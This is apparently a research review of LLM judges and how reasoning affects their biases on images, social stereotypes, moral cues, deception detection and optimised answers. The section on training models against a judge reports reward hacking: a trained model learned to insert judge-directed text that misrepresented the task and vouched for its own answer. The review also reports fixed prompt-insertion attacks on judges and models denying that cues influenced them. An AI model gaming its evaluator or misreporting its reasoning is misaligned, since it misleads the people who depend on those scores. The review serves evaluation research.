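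The last row shows Flex-Judge after Park and colleagues trained it to rank correct answers first, answers with only a visual error second, and answers with both errors last. This training used only about 3,000 examples. It roughly halved anchoring and reduced poor perception by a smaller amount. The same method raised the pairwise accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking from 66.3% to 69.1% on a general benchmark, so a model that already reasons at length can still benefit from training to check visual claims.

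### Missing, mismatched and irrelevant images

A judge that uses the image should give an answer a lower score when the image is removed. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested this and eight related biases with 1,804 items and 26 models. The judge scores an answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after the researchers change the question or the image.

Five of the changes remove or replace something the judge needs, so the score should drop. With $y$ for the original score and $\hat{y}$ for the new one, the measure for these tests is the average of

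$$\text{Deviation} = \frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}.$$

The other four changes shouldn't matter, so the score should stay the same. They are adding an unrelated image to a text-only task, adding a caption to the question, altering the image's appearance, and printing words from the question on the image. The measure for these is the average of

$$\text{Conformity} = 1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\max(y - 1,\, 10 - y)}.$$

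For both measures, 1 is the best possible value. A judge that lowers its score from 9 to 7 has a deviation of 0.25 and a conformity of 0.75.

The table compares six pairs of models, with the standard model first and the thinking model second. The researchers replaced the image with a black one in the "black image" test and with an unrelated picture in the "wrong image" test. The last column shows the average across all nine biases.

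| Judge | Black image | Wrong image | Unrelated image added | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.82 → 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.83 → 0.92 | 0.75 → 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.71 → 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.67 → 0.75 |
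| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.65 → 0.48 | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.34 → 0.18 | 0.62 → 0.53 | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.74 → 0.66 |

Thinking raised the overall average in five of the six pairs. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the judge examine everything in its prompt more thoroughly, but the wrong-image test doesn't support that explanation well. On that test, thinking helped two judges slightly, made almost no difference to two others, and made both Qwen judges clearly worse. To notice that an answer describes a different picture, a judge must compare the answer with the image. A black image is easier to notice because something is obviously missing.

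Qwen3-VL-8B is the only pair in which the Thinking version had the lower overall average, yet it gained the most from thinking in *Multi-Crit*. When the researchers removed both the question and the image, the Instruct version had a deviation of 0.91 and the Thinking version 0.41. The Thinking version seems better at comparing arguments but more willing to score an answer it cannot check. The two versions were trained separately, so the reasoning itself may not explain these differences.

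Thinking helped judges ignore some visual distractors. When an unrelated image was added to a text-only task, thinking made scores more stable in four of the six pairs of thinking and standard models and changed little in the other two. It also made scores more stable in all six pairs when the question came with a redundant caption. It made little difference when the researchers altered the image's appearance or printed words on it, and conformity changed by less than 0.04 in every pair.

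Differences between model families were larger than the effect of thinking. GPT-5.1, at high reasoning effort, had a deviation of 0.20 when given neither a question nor an image, equivalent to lowering a score of 9 to 7.4. Its overall average was 0.62, well below the 0.71 of Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking off. GPT-5.1 may have treated answers as acceptable by default unless something contradicted them. When Lee and colleagues let three judges decline to score, the judges declined 7% to 26% of the items, and their averages on the rest were slightly lower than before.

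Random variation also raises a judge's deviation and lowers its conformity. Deviation increases because it counts falls in the score but not rises, so random rises don't offset random falls. Lee and colleagues ran each test three times but didn't subtract the variation between runs from either measure.

As with BIRCH, telling the judge what to inspect helped. Lee and colleagues wrote a prompt that made the judge break the task into criteria and examine the question, image and answer separately before giving a score. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average from 0.66 to 0.73 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.61 to 0.65.

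### Familiar things with one detail changed

A judge checking whether a dog in a photo has four legs has to count them, even though the answer is nearly always four. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested this skill by altering pictures of familiar things, such as adding a fifth leg to a puma, adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, or removing one piece from a chessboard.

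Five models correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. On seven tasks with altered pictures, optical illusions and patterned grids, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar or expected one. Unaltered pictures, like easy pairs of answers, are a weak test because a model that remembers how many legs a puma has scores 100%, the same as a model that counts them.

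Three of the five models were thinking models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini) and two were standard (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1). The table gives their average accuracy in percent.

| Tasks | Thinking models | Standard models |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 18.3 | 15.2 |
| Chess pieces | 37.9 | 8.9 |
| Other six | 15.0 | 16.3 |

The thinking models' small overall advantage comes entirely from one task, counting chess pieces. Reasoning may help there because a model can list the pieces in text, row by row. The thinking models did slightly worse on the other six tasks, though the thinking and standard models aren't matched pairs.

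On a subset of the questions, Vo and colleagues found that thinking models' accuracy rose to about 40% as traces got longer, then fell. The share of familiar answers kept falling, so the longest traces must have produced more wrong answers of other kinds. For example, a model can stop assuming that a puma has four legs but still miscount them. Longer traces may simply go with harder pictures, as they may with harder text questions. When o4-mini could use tools to crop and zoom, its accuracy kept rising with time spent, but it used the tools on only 30% of questions.

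The visual information seems to be available to the models, since a simple classifier trained on the output of their vision encoders counted the legs with 95% accuracy. Removing the pictures' backgrounds raised the five models' accuracy from 17% to 38%, probably because it made the familiar subject harder to recognise.

Later models do better on some of these tasks. According to *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 33.1% on the altered logos and gave the familiar answer 64% of the time, while GPT-4.1 scored 12.1% and gave the familiar answer 84% of the time. But progress on counting has been uneven. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which uses a different set of altered images, GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on the originals and 15.1% on the altered versions. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a much smaller standard model, scored 14.8% on the altered versions.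 GPT-5 did much better than Qwen on other kinds of question, such as whether an object was present (57.7% against 31.9%).

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of thinking on altered images. It uses 554 pairs of normal and altered images, mostly with small numbers of things to count. With reasoning off, 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of any model on normal images (96.9%) but only 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google.

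The researchers then turned on thinking, with up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning, in four hybrid models (a small and a large one from each of two families). Average accuracy on altered images rose by 3.8 points in the multiple-choice format and by 4.6 points when the models completed a sentence with the count. The share of familiar answers fell by 3.2 and 4.1 points, respectively.

Warning the models in two sentences that some images had been altered, and that they should count only what they saw, worked about as well. It raised the average multiple-choice accuracy of all 16 models by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted had the same effect. An evaluator who expects unusual images can include the warning using very few tokens, while thinking can add thousands to each verdict.

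## Does thinking improve judgments about people, morals and truth?

Thinking improves these judgments less reliably than it improves the grading of maths or code. When it is unclear from a story which of two people did something, some thinking models guess more often than standard ones, and their guesses tend to follow stereotypes. On moral choices, thinking makes models less influenced by a user's wishes but more influenced by biased examples. In a test with hotel reviews, two of three thinking models trusted the reviews less than their standard counterparts did, and the third trusted them more.

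### Questions the story doesn't answer

When a judge assesses people, the right verdict is often that it doesn't have enough information. The standard test of social bias, the Bias Benchmark for QA (question answering), relies on such cases. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *BBQ*, generated 58,492 multiple-choice questions from handwritten templates, each based on a documented stereotype about age, disability, race, religion or another characteristic. Every story has an ambiguous version and a clarified one, as in this example about age:

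| | Ambiguous | Clarified |
|---|---|---|
| Story | New members of a book club meet its organisers, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old. | The same, but the 22-year-old also hangs back after forgetting some members' names. |
| Who was forgetful? | Unknown | The 22-year-old |
| Who was not forgetful? | Unknown | The 78-year-old |

The options are always the two people and some form of "unknown". Other versions swap the two people, so the facts sometimes support the stereotype and sometimes contradict it.

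A capable reasoner can get the ambiguous version right by noticing that the story says nothing about anyone's memory. It may still associate old age with forgetfulness, but the association has no chance to affect the answer. The benchmark's bias score for ambiguous stories has the same limitation. If $A$ is accuracy and $q$ is the share of answers naming a person that follow the stereotype, the score is

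$$s = (1 - A)(2q - 1).$$

A model that is 60% accurate and follows the stereotype in three quarters of its errors scores 0.20. A model that is 98% accurate scores only 0.02 even if all its errors follow the stereotype, which is another ceiling effect. Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero doesn't prove a model is unbiased.

Recent thinking models are close to this ceiling. *BiasTrace* tested two Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-120B on 31,372 BBQ questions, and error rates on the ambiguous ones were between 0.16% and 2.28%. A prompt to use only the given context and beware of bias made Qwen3-14B more cautious. Its errors on ambiguous stories fell from 1.30% to 0.16%, but its errors on clarified stories rose from 11% to 29%, mostly because it answered "unknown" when the story contained the answer. An evaluator therefore needs scores for both ambiguous and clarified stories.

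### What BBQ accuracy tracks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation strength of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

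They illustrate the reason with an item that says Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, so low accuracy doesn't establish that a model is biased. High accuracy shows that a model can decline to make an unsupported inference when "unknown" is one of the options. That is useful, because the model avoids attributing a trait to someone without evidence. But it is weak evidence of how the model would rank two job applicants if it had to.

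The result doesn't imply that high-scoring models have hidden biases or that thinking causes high scores. Stronger models tend to do better on many benchmarks at once, and Desai and colleagues did not control for this general ability. The other bias benchmarks are also a poor standard, because they often give conflicting results. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks. The finding still matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model.

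### How thinking leads to stereotyped answers

*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* compares three standard models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The standard models also wrote out their steps, as the prompt asked. The table gives percentages for the standard model first, then the thinking model. The bias score is the gap between the share of answers that follow the stereotype and the share that go against it.

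| Pair | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.9 → 84.3 | 3.4 → 6.6 | 83.6 → 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 → 78.9 | 7.1 → 7.9 | 87.7 → 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.7 → 91.7 | 1.0 → 5.2 | 89.7 → 95.4 |

The thinking models were better at using evidence but worse at recognising when there was none, perhaps because they were more willing to name someone. That helps on clarified stories and hurts on ambiguous ones. Although they made more unsupported guesses, those guesses don't seem to have been more likely to follow a stereotype. The bias score divided by the error rate, which measures how far errors lean towards stereotypes, was about 48% for the standard Qwen2.5-7B and 42% for its thinking version. It was almost the same for both Llama models, and lower for the thinking version of Qwen2.5-32B than for the standard one.

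The researchers also made two of the thinking models skip their reasoning, and average accuracy fell by more than 10 points. But these models had learned to reason before every answer, so this isn't a fair test of a standard judge.

In one trace, a model correctly began with "unknown", then speculated about age and technology and chose the stereotyped answer. Human annotators checked 300 traces from wrong answers and found that 85% repeated a stereotype as a justification and 74% introduced details that weren't in the story. Without the same counts for correct answers, it is hard to know how well these patterns distinguish good reasoning from bad.

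*BiasTrace* makes that comparison on a much larger scale. A model labelled each trace for six behaviours, including "overthinking", which means excessive doubt or returning to the same options more than three times. The researchers then tested which labels predicted a biased answer, meaning a wrong answer that follows the stereotype. Only 0.72% of the Qwen3 answers were biased in this sense.

Overthinking was the strongest predictor of a biased answer. Its coefficient implies that it multiplied the odds of one by nearly 8, or by 2.47 after the researchers controlled for trace length. The smaller increase would raise a rate of 0.7% to about 1.7%. Length thus accounts for much of the association, and difficulty may explain some of the rest, as in the earlier studies of long traces.

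The researchers conclude that biased answers often come from subtle behaviours rather than openly stereotyped reasoning, but their results only partly support this. Unsupported assumptions about a group didn't significantly predict bias overall, though they predicted it much more strongly in ambiguous stories, where most of the biased answers occurred.

GPT-OSS-120B never overthought, and it gave fewer biased answers at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. At least half of its low-effort responses contained no reasoning, so comparing the two settings is close to comparing the same model with and without thinking. More reasoning helped this model, but not the models trained on R1's outputs.

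Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, found that bias in a model's written steps correlated only loosely with bias in its answers (below 0.6 in most cases). Asking for steps made some of the five models more biased and others less, but inserting unbiased steps into the prompt reduced bias in all five, which is more direct evidence that the content of the reasoning affects the answer. An evaluator can't treat unbiased steps as proof that a verdict is fair, but can still improve verdicts by improving the reasoning.

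### Pushing a model both ways

A model that chooses each side half the time may still be easier to sway toward one side than the other. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) test this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* by asking for the same choice without a cue, with a cue favouring group A, and with the same cue favouring group B.

In a small pilot, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off had to decide which patients to treat first after a mass-casualty incident. It chose those who arrived on foot from a bus terminal 47% of the time, and those who arrived by private ambulance from a residential community the rest of the time.

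| Cue | Chose the patients on foot |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Chief of emergency medicine prefers the patients on foot | 81% |
| Chief of emergency medicine prefers the ambulance patients | 88% |

The model looks neutral without a cue, but a cue favouring either group moved it toward the patients on foot. Blandfort and colleagues measure each cue's effect as the change in the log-odds of choosing the group it favours. The change was +1.57 for the cue favouring the patients on foot and −2.11 for the cue favouring the ambulance patients, where the negative value means that the cue backfired. The asymmetry is the difference between the two values, 3.68.

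The main study used five model families and seven kinds of cue, such as a user's preference, a survey result, or three examples that always favour one group. In the first task, a moral triage, the model chose which of two groups of 1 to 10 people to save. The second task used ambiguous BBQ stories without the "unknown" option, and the third used everyday dilemmas. A cue changed the choice rate by 12 to 18 points on average, while repeating the prompt without a cue changed it by 1 to 2.5 points.

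Among the combinations of model, topic and cue that looked neutral at first, 44% in the triage and 39% in BBQ had a significant asymmetry. After correction for the large number of tests, these shares were 43% and 29%. The share was only 9% for the everyday dilemmas, where the cues referred to values such as honesty instead of naming one of the options.

The table shows the average size of the push in log-odds, ignoring direction, with thinking off and on. Thinking was set to low effort. Llama has no thinking mode, so the researchers told it to reason step by step instead. A fault at the provider prevented Grok's BBQ test.

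| Model | Moral triage | BBQ without "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.42 → 1.46 | 1.00 → 1.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.48 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.56 → 1.11 | 0.86 → 1.24 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.22 → 0.85 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.88 → 0.57 | 0.89 → 0.71 |

In the triage, thinking made four of the five models harder to sway and reduced their average asymmetry. In BBQ, it made three of the four models easier to sway. With thinking, the share of BBQ conditions with a significant asymmetry rose from 21% to 46% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 39% to 21% for DeepSeek.

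The triage result may reflect the sizes of the groups rather than resistance to cues. Models saved the larger group 97% of the time with thinking on and 82% with it off. Each group was the larger one equally often, so a model that always saves more lives chooses each group half the time and looks neutral. Only 10 of the 100 combinations of group sizes are ties, so a cue that decided every tie and nothing else would move the choice rate from 50% to 55%.

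The BBQ stories contain no such deciding fact. The stronger pushes there fit the earlier suggestion that thinking makes a model more decisive in whichever direction it already leans. But a model that must choose and has no other evidence isn't obviously wrong to follow a cue.

The effect of thinking also depended on the cue. Thinking reduced the effect of social pressure (a user's preference, an emotional appeal or an assigned role) by 65% on average in the triage, and by 5% to 26% in BBQ. But it more than tripled the effect of biased examples in both tasks. The size of this increase is uncertain for Qwen in the triage, because Qwen often gave no valid answer when it saw biased examples with thinking on. In their traces, models often treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. An evaluator who puts sample verdicts in a thinking judge's prompt should check that the verdicts don't all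 favour the same kind of candidate.

Asking the model whether a cue affected it cannot replace testing both directions. In 78% of the trials where a cue had backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had any effect.

### Believing what people write

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, asked eight models whether the writers of hotel reviews were lying. They used 100 truthful and 100 deceptive reviews and three prompts, for 4,800 judgments. Truth bias is the share of reviews that a model judges truthful, so an unbiased model would score 50%. The table gives percentages averaged over the prompts, with the standard model first and the thinking model second.

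| Pair | Judged truthful | Deceptive reviews caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 91 → 55 | 16 → 65 | 57 → 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku / 3.7 Sonnet | 67 → 45 | 42 → 69 | 59 → 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 55 → 79 | 47 → 28 | 52 → 57 |

On average, the thinking models judged 59% of reviews truthful and the standard models 71%. Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning interrupts a default tendency to believe. But in the DeepSeek pair, which is the most closely related of the three, the thinking model judged more reviews truthful than the standard one. The models in the OpenAI and Anthropic pairs are matched only by company. The averages also leave out o4-mini, a thinking model that caught only 7% of deceptive reviews with the neutral prompt.

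All three thinking models were somewhat more accurate than their counterparts. R1 was the worst of the three at catching deceptive reviews, but it recognised truthful ones so much more often than its counterpart that its overall accuracy was still higher. Accuracy alone would therefore hide R1's weakness at catching deception.

According to the paper, thinking models are still more trusting than people. That comparison relies on earlier research, since no people judged these reviews, and the thinking models' high average is largely due to R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned slightly toward disbelief. When the prompt raised the possibility of deception, the share of reviews judged truthful fell from 67% to 29% for Sonnet and from 93% to 69% for R1.

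A model can check little in a hotel review, because it can't verify whether the writer enjoyed the stay. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) finds that models tend to treat factual plausibility as a sign of honesty, which doesn't help them judge personal experiences, and that truth bias varies more between datasets than between languages. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) also reports large differences between datasets, so the averages from hotel reviews may not hold for interviews or news.

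Barkett and colleagues interpret high truth bias as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. But the user in their test expressed no opinion about the reviews, so believing the reviews is closer to credulity. Studies of sycophancy itself have mixed results. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy in final answers but sometimes masks it with a plausible justification. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that thinking models give in to pressure as much as standard ones do.

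A false premise can mislead a thinking model even in maths, where the model could check it. In *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort accepted 36% of self-contradictory problems. The figure rose to 70% when problems beyond its ability were excluded.

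## Can persuasive or optimised answers mislead a reasoning judge?

Both persuasive and optimised answers can mislead a thinking judge. When a poor answer contains a fixed trick meant to raise its score, thinking judges usually score it lower than standard judges do. But a model trained on a thinking judge's verdicts can learn to write answers that deceive that judge. In one experiment, such answers also deceived a stronger judge and the judge used by a popular benchmark.

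### Why optimised answers are a harder test

Benchmark items stay the same, so they become easier to judge as the judge improves, while optimised answers become harder. Training a model on a judge's verdicts is in effect a search for answers that the judge scores highly, and if the judge learns to reject one kind of bad answer, the search can still find another. Researchers call this reward hacking when the model earns higher rewards without doing its task better.

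A judge's weakness can matter in such a search even if few answers trigger it. Suppose a judge gives top marks to a kind of worthless answer that a model writes once in 100,000 attempts. A benchmark of 3,000 ordinary answers has only about a 3% chance of containing one. A training run that grades 1.2 million answers would produce about 12 even if the model never changed, and each time the judge rewards one, the model becomes more likely to write another.

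### When the judge can read the answer's reasoning

Fluent reasoning can also make an answer persuasive without any optimisation. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess answers to factual questions and maths problems, with and without the answering model's reasoning. The judges had to reply with a single word, so the study tests how they respond to another model's reasoning, not whether their own thinking helps.

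The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that judges accepted on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, first without the reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 → 92 | 34 → 98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 86 | 23 → 91 |
| GPT-4o | 30 → 29 | 17 → 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 → 23 | 18 → 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 → 8 | 12 → 63 |

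Seeing Qwen3-8B's reasoning made the weaker judges accept more wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude accepted fewer, and Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges are more selective. But some of this is just strictness, since Claude also rejected 44% of the correct answers when it saw the reasoning, up from 9%. Its accuracy still rose from 76% to 84% because only 23% of the answers were correct. If half had been correct, seeing the reasoning would have lowered Claude's accuracy from 81% to 74% at the same error rates, while DeepSeek-V3.1's would still have risen slightly, from 73% to 76%.

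DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. Tu and colleagues suggest that its reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. A judge that rejects a weak model's wrong answers may therefore still accept wrong answers from a strong model.

On easy maths problems, seeing the reasoning made Qwen3-8B a more accurate judge even though it caught fewer wrong answers. The model had correctly answered 94% of a sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its accuracy in judging those answers rose from 75% to 95% when it saw the reasoning, but only because it then accepted nearly all of them, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12. On a harder maths set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy fell from 68% to 58%, and GPT-4o's fell from 96% to 90%.

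To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, such as one about the Earth's orbit. The insertions did not affect whether the answers were correct, but they lowered the share that Qwen3-8B accepted from 91% to 61%, and the share that GPT-4o accepted from 49% to 18%. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1%, although 45% of the answers were correct. Making the inserted sentences false lowered Qwen3-8B's rate further, to 48%, but GPT-4o's rate was slightly higher with false sentences (23%) than with true ones. Fluency and factual accuracy both mattered, but fluency had the more consistent effect.

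Persuasive explanations may also mislead judges that reason first. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations made image judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and that reasoning before the verdict didn't remove the effect.

### Training models to please a judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model learns from a judge's scores, using an experiment with three roles.

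| Role | Models | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Reference judge | gpt-oss-120b, a large open thinking model | Provides the scores that the training judges learn from, and independently scores the trained models |
| Training judge | Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, either standard or thinking | Learns to match the reference judge, then provides the rewards |
| Trained model | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Qwen3 4B | Answers general user requests and learns from the rewards |

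The trained model never receives the reference judge's scores. If the training judge's scores rise while the reference judge's scores fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge.

Every standard training judge ended up overrating the models trained against it. Most of these models eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but the reference judge scored them very poorly by the end. Using a larger standard judge only delayed the fall in reference scores. With thinking judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

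The high reference scores did not mean that the answers were good. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from the Llama model trained with the 4B thinking judge and found that it had learned to avoid the task. In every output, it added text aimed at the judge that misrepresented what the task required and vouched for the answer. The reference judge's prompt already included an instruction to mark down answers crafted to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen the prompt didn't solve the problem.

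The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The small Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, but a version trained with a thinking judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86.2% on them, about the same as o3. The Qwen models trained with thinking judges did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so training with a thinking judge doesn't always produce such effective deception.

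A training judge's agreement with the reference judge beforehand did not predict the outcome well. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement before training the model | Final reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Standard 14B, given rubrics by the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
| Thinking 4B, taught with the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
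| Thinking 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |

The two thinking 4B judges had almost the same agreement, but only the one that learned from the reference judge's reasoning led to high reference scores, so thinking alone was not enough. Perhaps this judge copied the reference judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so that answers that misled it also misled the reference judge. The other judges may have had different weaknesses, which the reference judge could detect. Since GPT-4.1 was misled too, several models must share some of these weaknesses.

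Liu and colleagues also found that training with a judge that reasoned for longer led to higher scores from the reference judge. The low-effort judge used about 43 tokens per verdict and the high-effort one about 980. But the reference judge can be deceived, so the higher scores might reflect better answers or better deception, and they don't establish that more reasoning made the training safer.

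### Why thinking judges can still resist fixed attacks

Huang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about thinking judges. They used attacks from *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Most of these attacks insert a fixed piece of text into a poor answer. The table gives a measure of how inflated the poor answer's score is (lower is better). Each cell shows the standard judge first and the thinking judge second.

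| Pair | No attack | Average under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | −0.26 / −0.43 | −0.08 / −0.15 | 0.18 / 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | −0.21 / −0.32 | −0.13 / −0.07 | 0.08 / 0.25 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct / Thinking | −0.13 / −0.41 | 0.07 / −0.22 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Instruct / Thinking | −0.11 / −0.38 | 0.04 / −0.17 | 0.15 / 0.22 |

Under attack, the thinking judge did better in three of the four pairs, with QwQ-32B as the exception. Huang and colleagues attribute this to careful checking during reasoning, which they say makes the judge less susceptible to inserted text. But the thinking judges already did better without an attack, and the attacks moved them at least as much as they moved the standard judges. Their advantage therefore seems to come from being better at recognising poor answers rather than from being harder to influence.

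This is compatible with the training experiment. A fixed attack isn't adjusted to a particular judge's responses, so a judge that examines the answer closely may well reject it. Training discards the attempts that fail this examination and reinforces the ones that pass. The model can then learn to write text that leads the judge's reasoning to the wrong conclusion, so the reasoning itself can become part of the weakness. One weakness that training might find is superficial reflection bias, the attraction to reasoning-like text that Wang and colleagues proposed.

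Li and colleagues saw a similar difference between fixed and optimised attacks on a commercial judge from Alibaba. Standard attacks had little effect on it, but optimised text with a long suffix raised its scores. In wider tests, which included seven optimisation-based attacks, they found no consistent advantage for reasoning-oriented judges.

### What a static benchmark leaves untested

A benchmark estimates how often a judge errs on answers like those in the benchmark. A model trained against the judge may produce very different answers, so the estimate may not apply to them. Even without such training, a small test set can overstate a judge's accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

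Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a judge's weaknesses can be predicted to cause trouble before training starts. They trained a small model on maths problems with seven different judges and tracked 14 known kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept. For each kind, they calculated its exposure:

$$\text{Exposure} = N \times p \times a,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of the model's answers that are of this kind, and $a$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a trick that the model uses 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. One that the model uses 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time earns about 3.1, so the model should exploit it first.

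In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a weakness, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The weakness the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Exposure separated exploited weaknesses from the rest with an AUC of 0.974, while the judge's benchmark accuracy had an AUC of 0.379, worse than chance. In one comparison, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

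Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method rewards each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. On hard problems, most honest attempts fail, so a worthless answer that the judge accepts gets a boost about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. A trial run on easy problems could therefore make a vulnerable judge look safe.

Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model these tricks beforehand, because it almost never used them on its own and didn't exploit the judge in control runs without this teaching. The method also covers only known tricks, so it would probably have missed the strategy that Liu and colleagues' Llama model developed during training.

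A good benchmark score is therefore reasonable evidence for using a judge on ordinary answers, but weak evidence for using it to supply rewards in training. To test that second use, a developer would need to train a model against the judge and have people read the results, especially after a sudden rise in scores. A second model judge is a weaker safeguard than human readers, since GPT-4.1 was misled by answers optimised against a different judge.

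## How should evaluators set the difficulty of test items?

A pair of answers that is hard for one judge can be easy for another, so evaluators should set difficulty using the judge they want to test. They should try the items on that judge first, include enough items that it sometimes gets wrong, and check the labels on those items with extra care. They should also keep some ordinary items, because hard items alone don't show how often a judge fails in everyday use.

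### How much information an item carries

Test designers developed item response theory for human exams. It puts ability and difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that judge $j$ gets item $i$ right is

$$P_{ij} = s(\theta_j - \beta_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the judge's ability, $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty and $s$ is the logistic function. When the two are equal, the judge is right half the time. The difference $\theta_j - \beta_i$ plays the same role as the quality gap $d$ in the model of position bias.

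The information that one verdict gives about ability is $P(1-P)$. More information means less uncertainty in the estimate.

| Accuracy on the item | $P(1-P)$ | Items needed to match 100 at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 278 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 1,276 |

An item that the judge gets right 98% of the time therefore carries about a thirteenth of the information of one at 50%.

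The same quantity limits how small a position bias a test can detect. If $I$ is the sum of $P(1-P)$ over all verdicts, with every pair in both orders, then the smallest bias that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$b_{\min} = \frac{2.8}{\sqrt{I}}.$$

For a bias of 0.5, $I$ has to be about 31. This requires about as many pairs as in the earlier table on position bias, though somewhat fewer at 98% accuracy (about 800 instead of 920).

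One complication is that a judge can also score 50% on pairs by guessing. If it guesses whenever it can't tell the answers apart, a pair at 50% reveals nothing about its ability. With a guessing rate of $c$, the information about ability becomes

$$\frac{1-P}{P}\left(\frac{P-c}{1-c}\right)^2,$$

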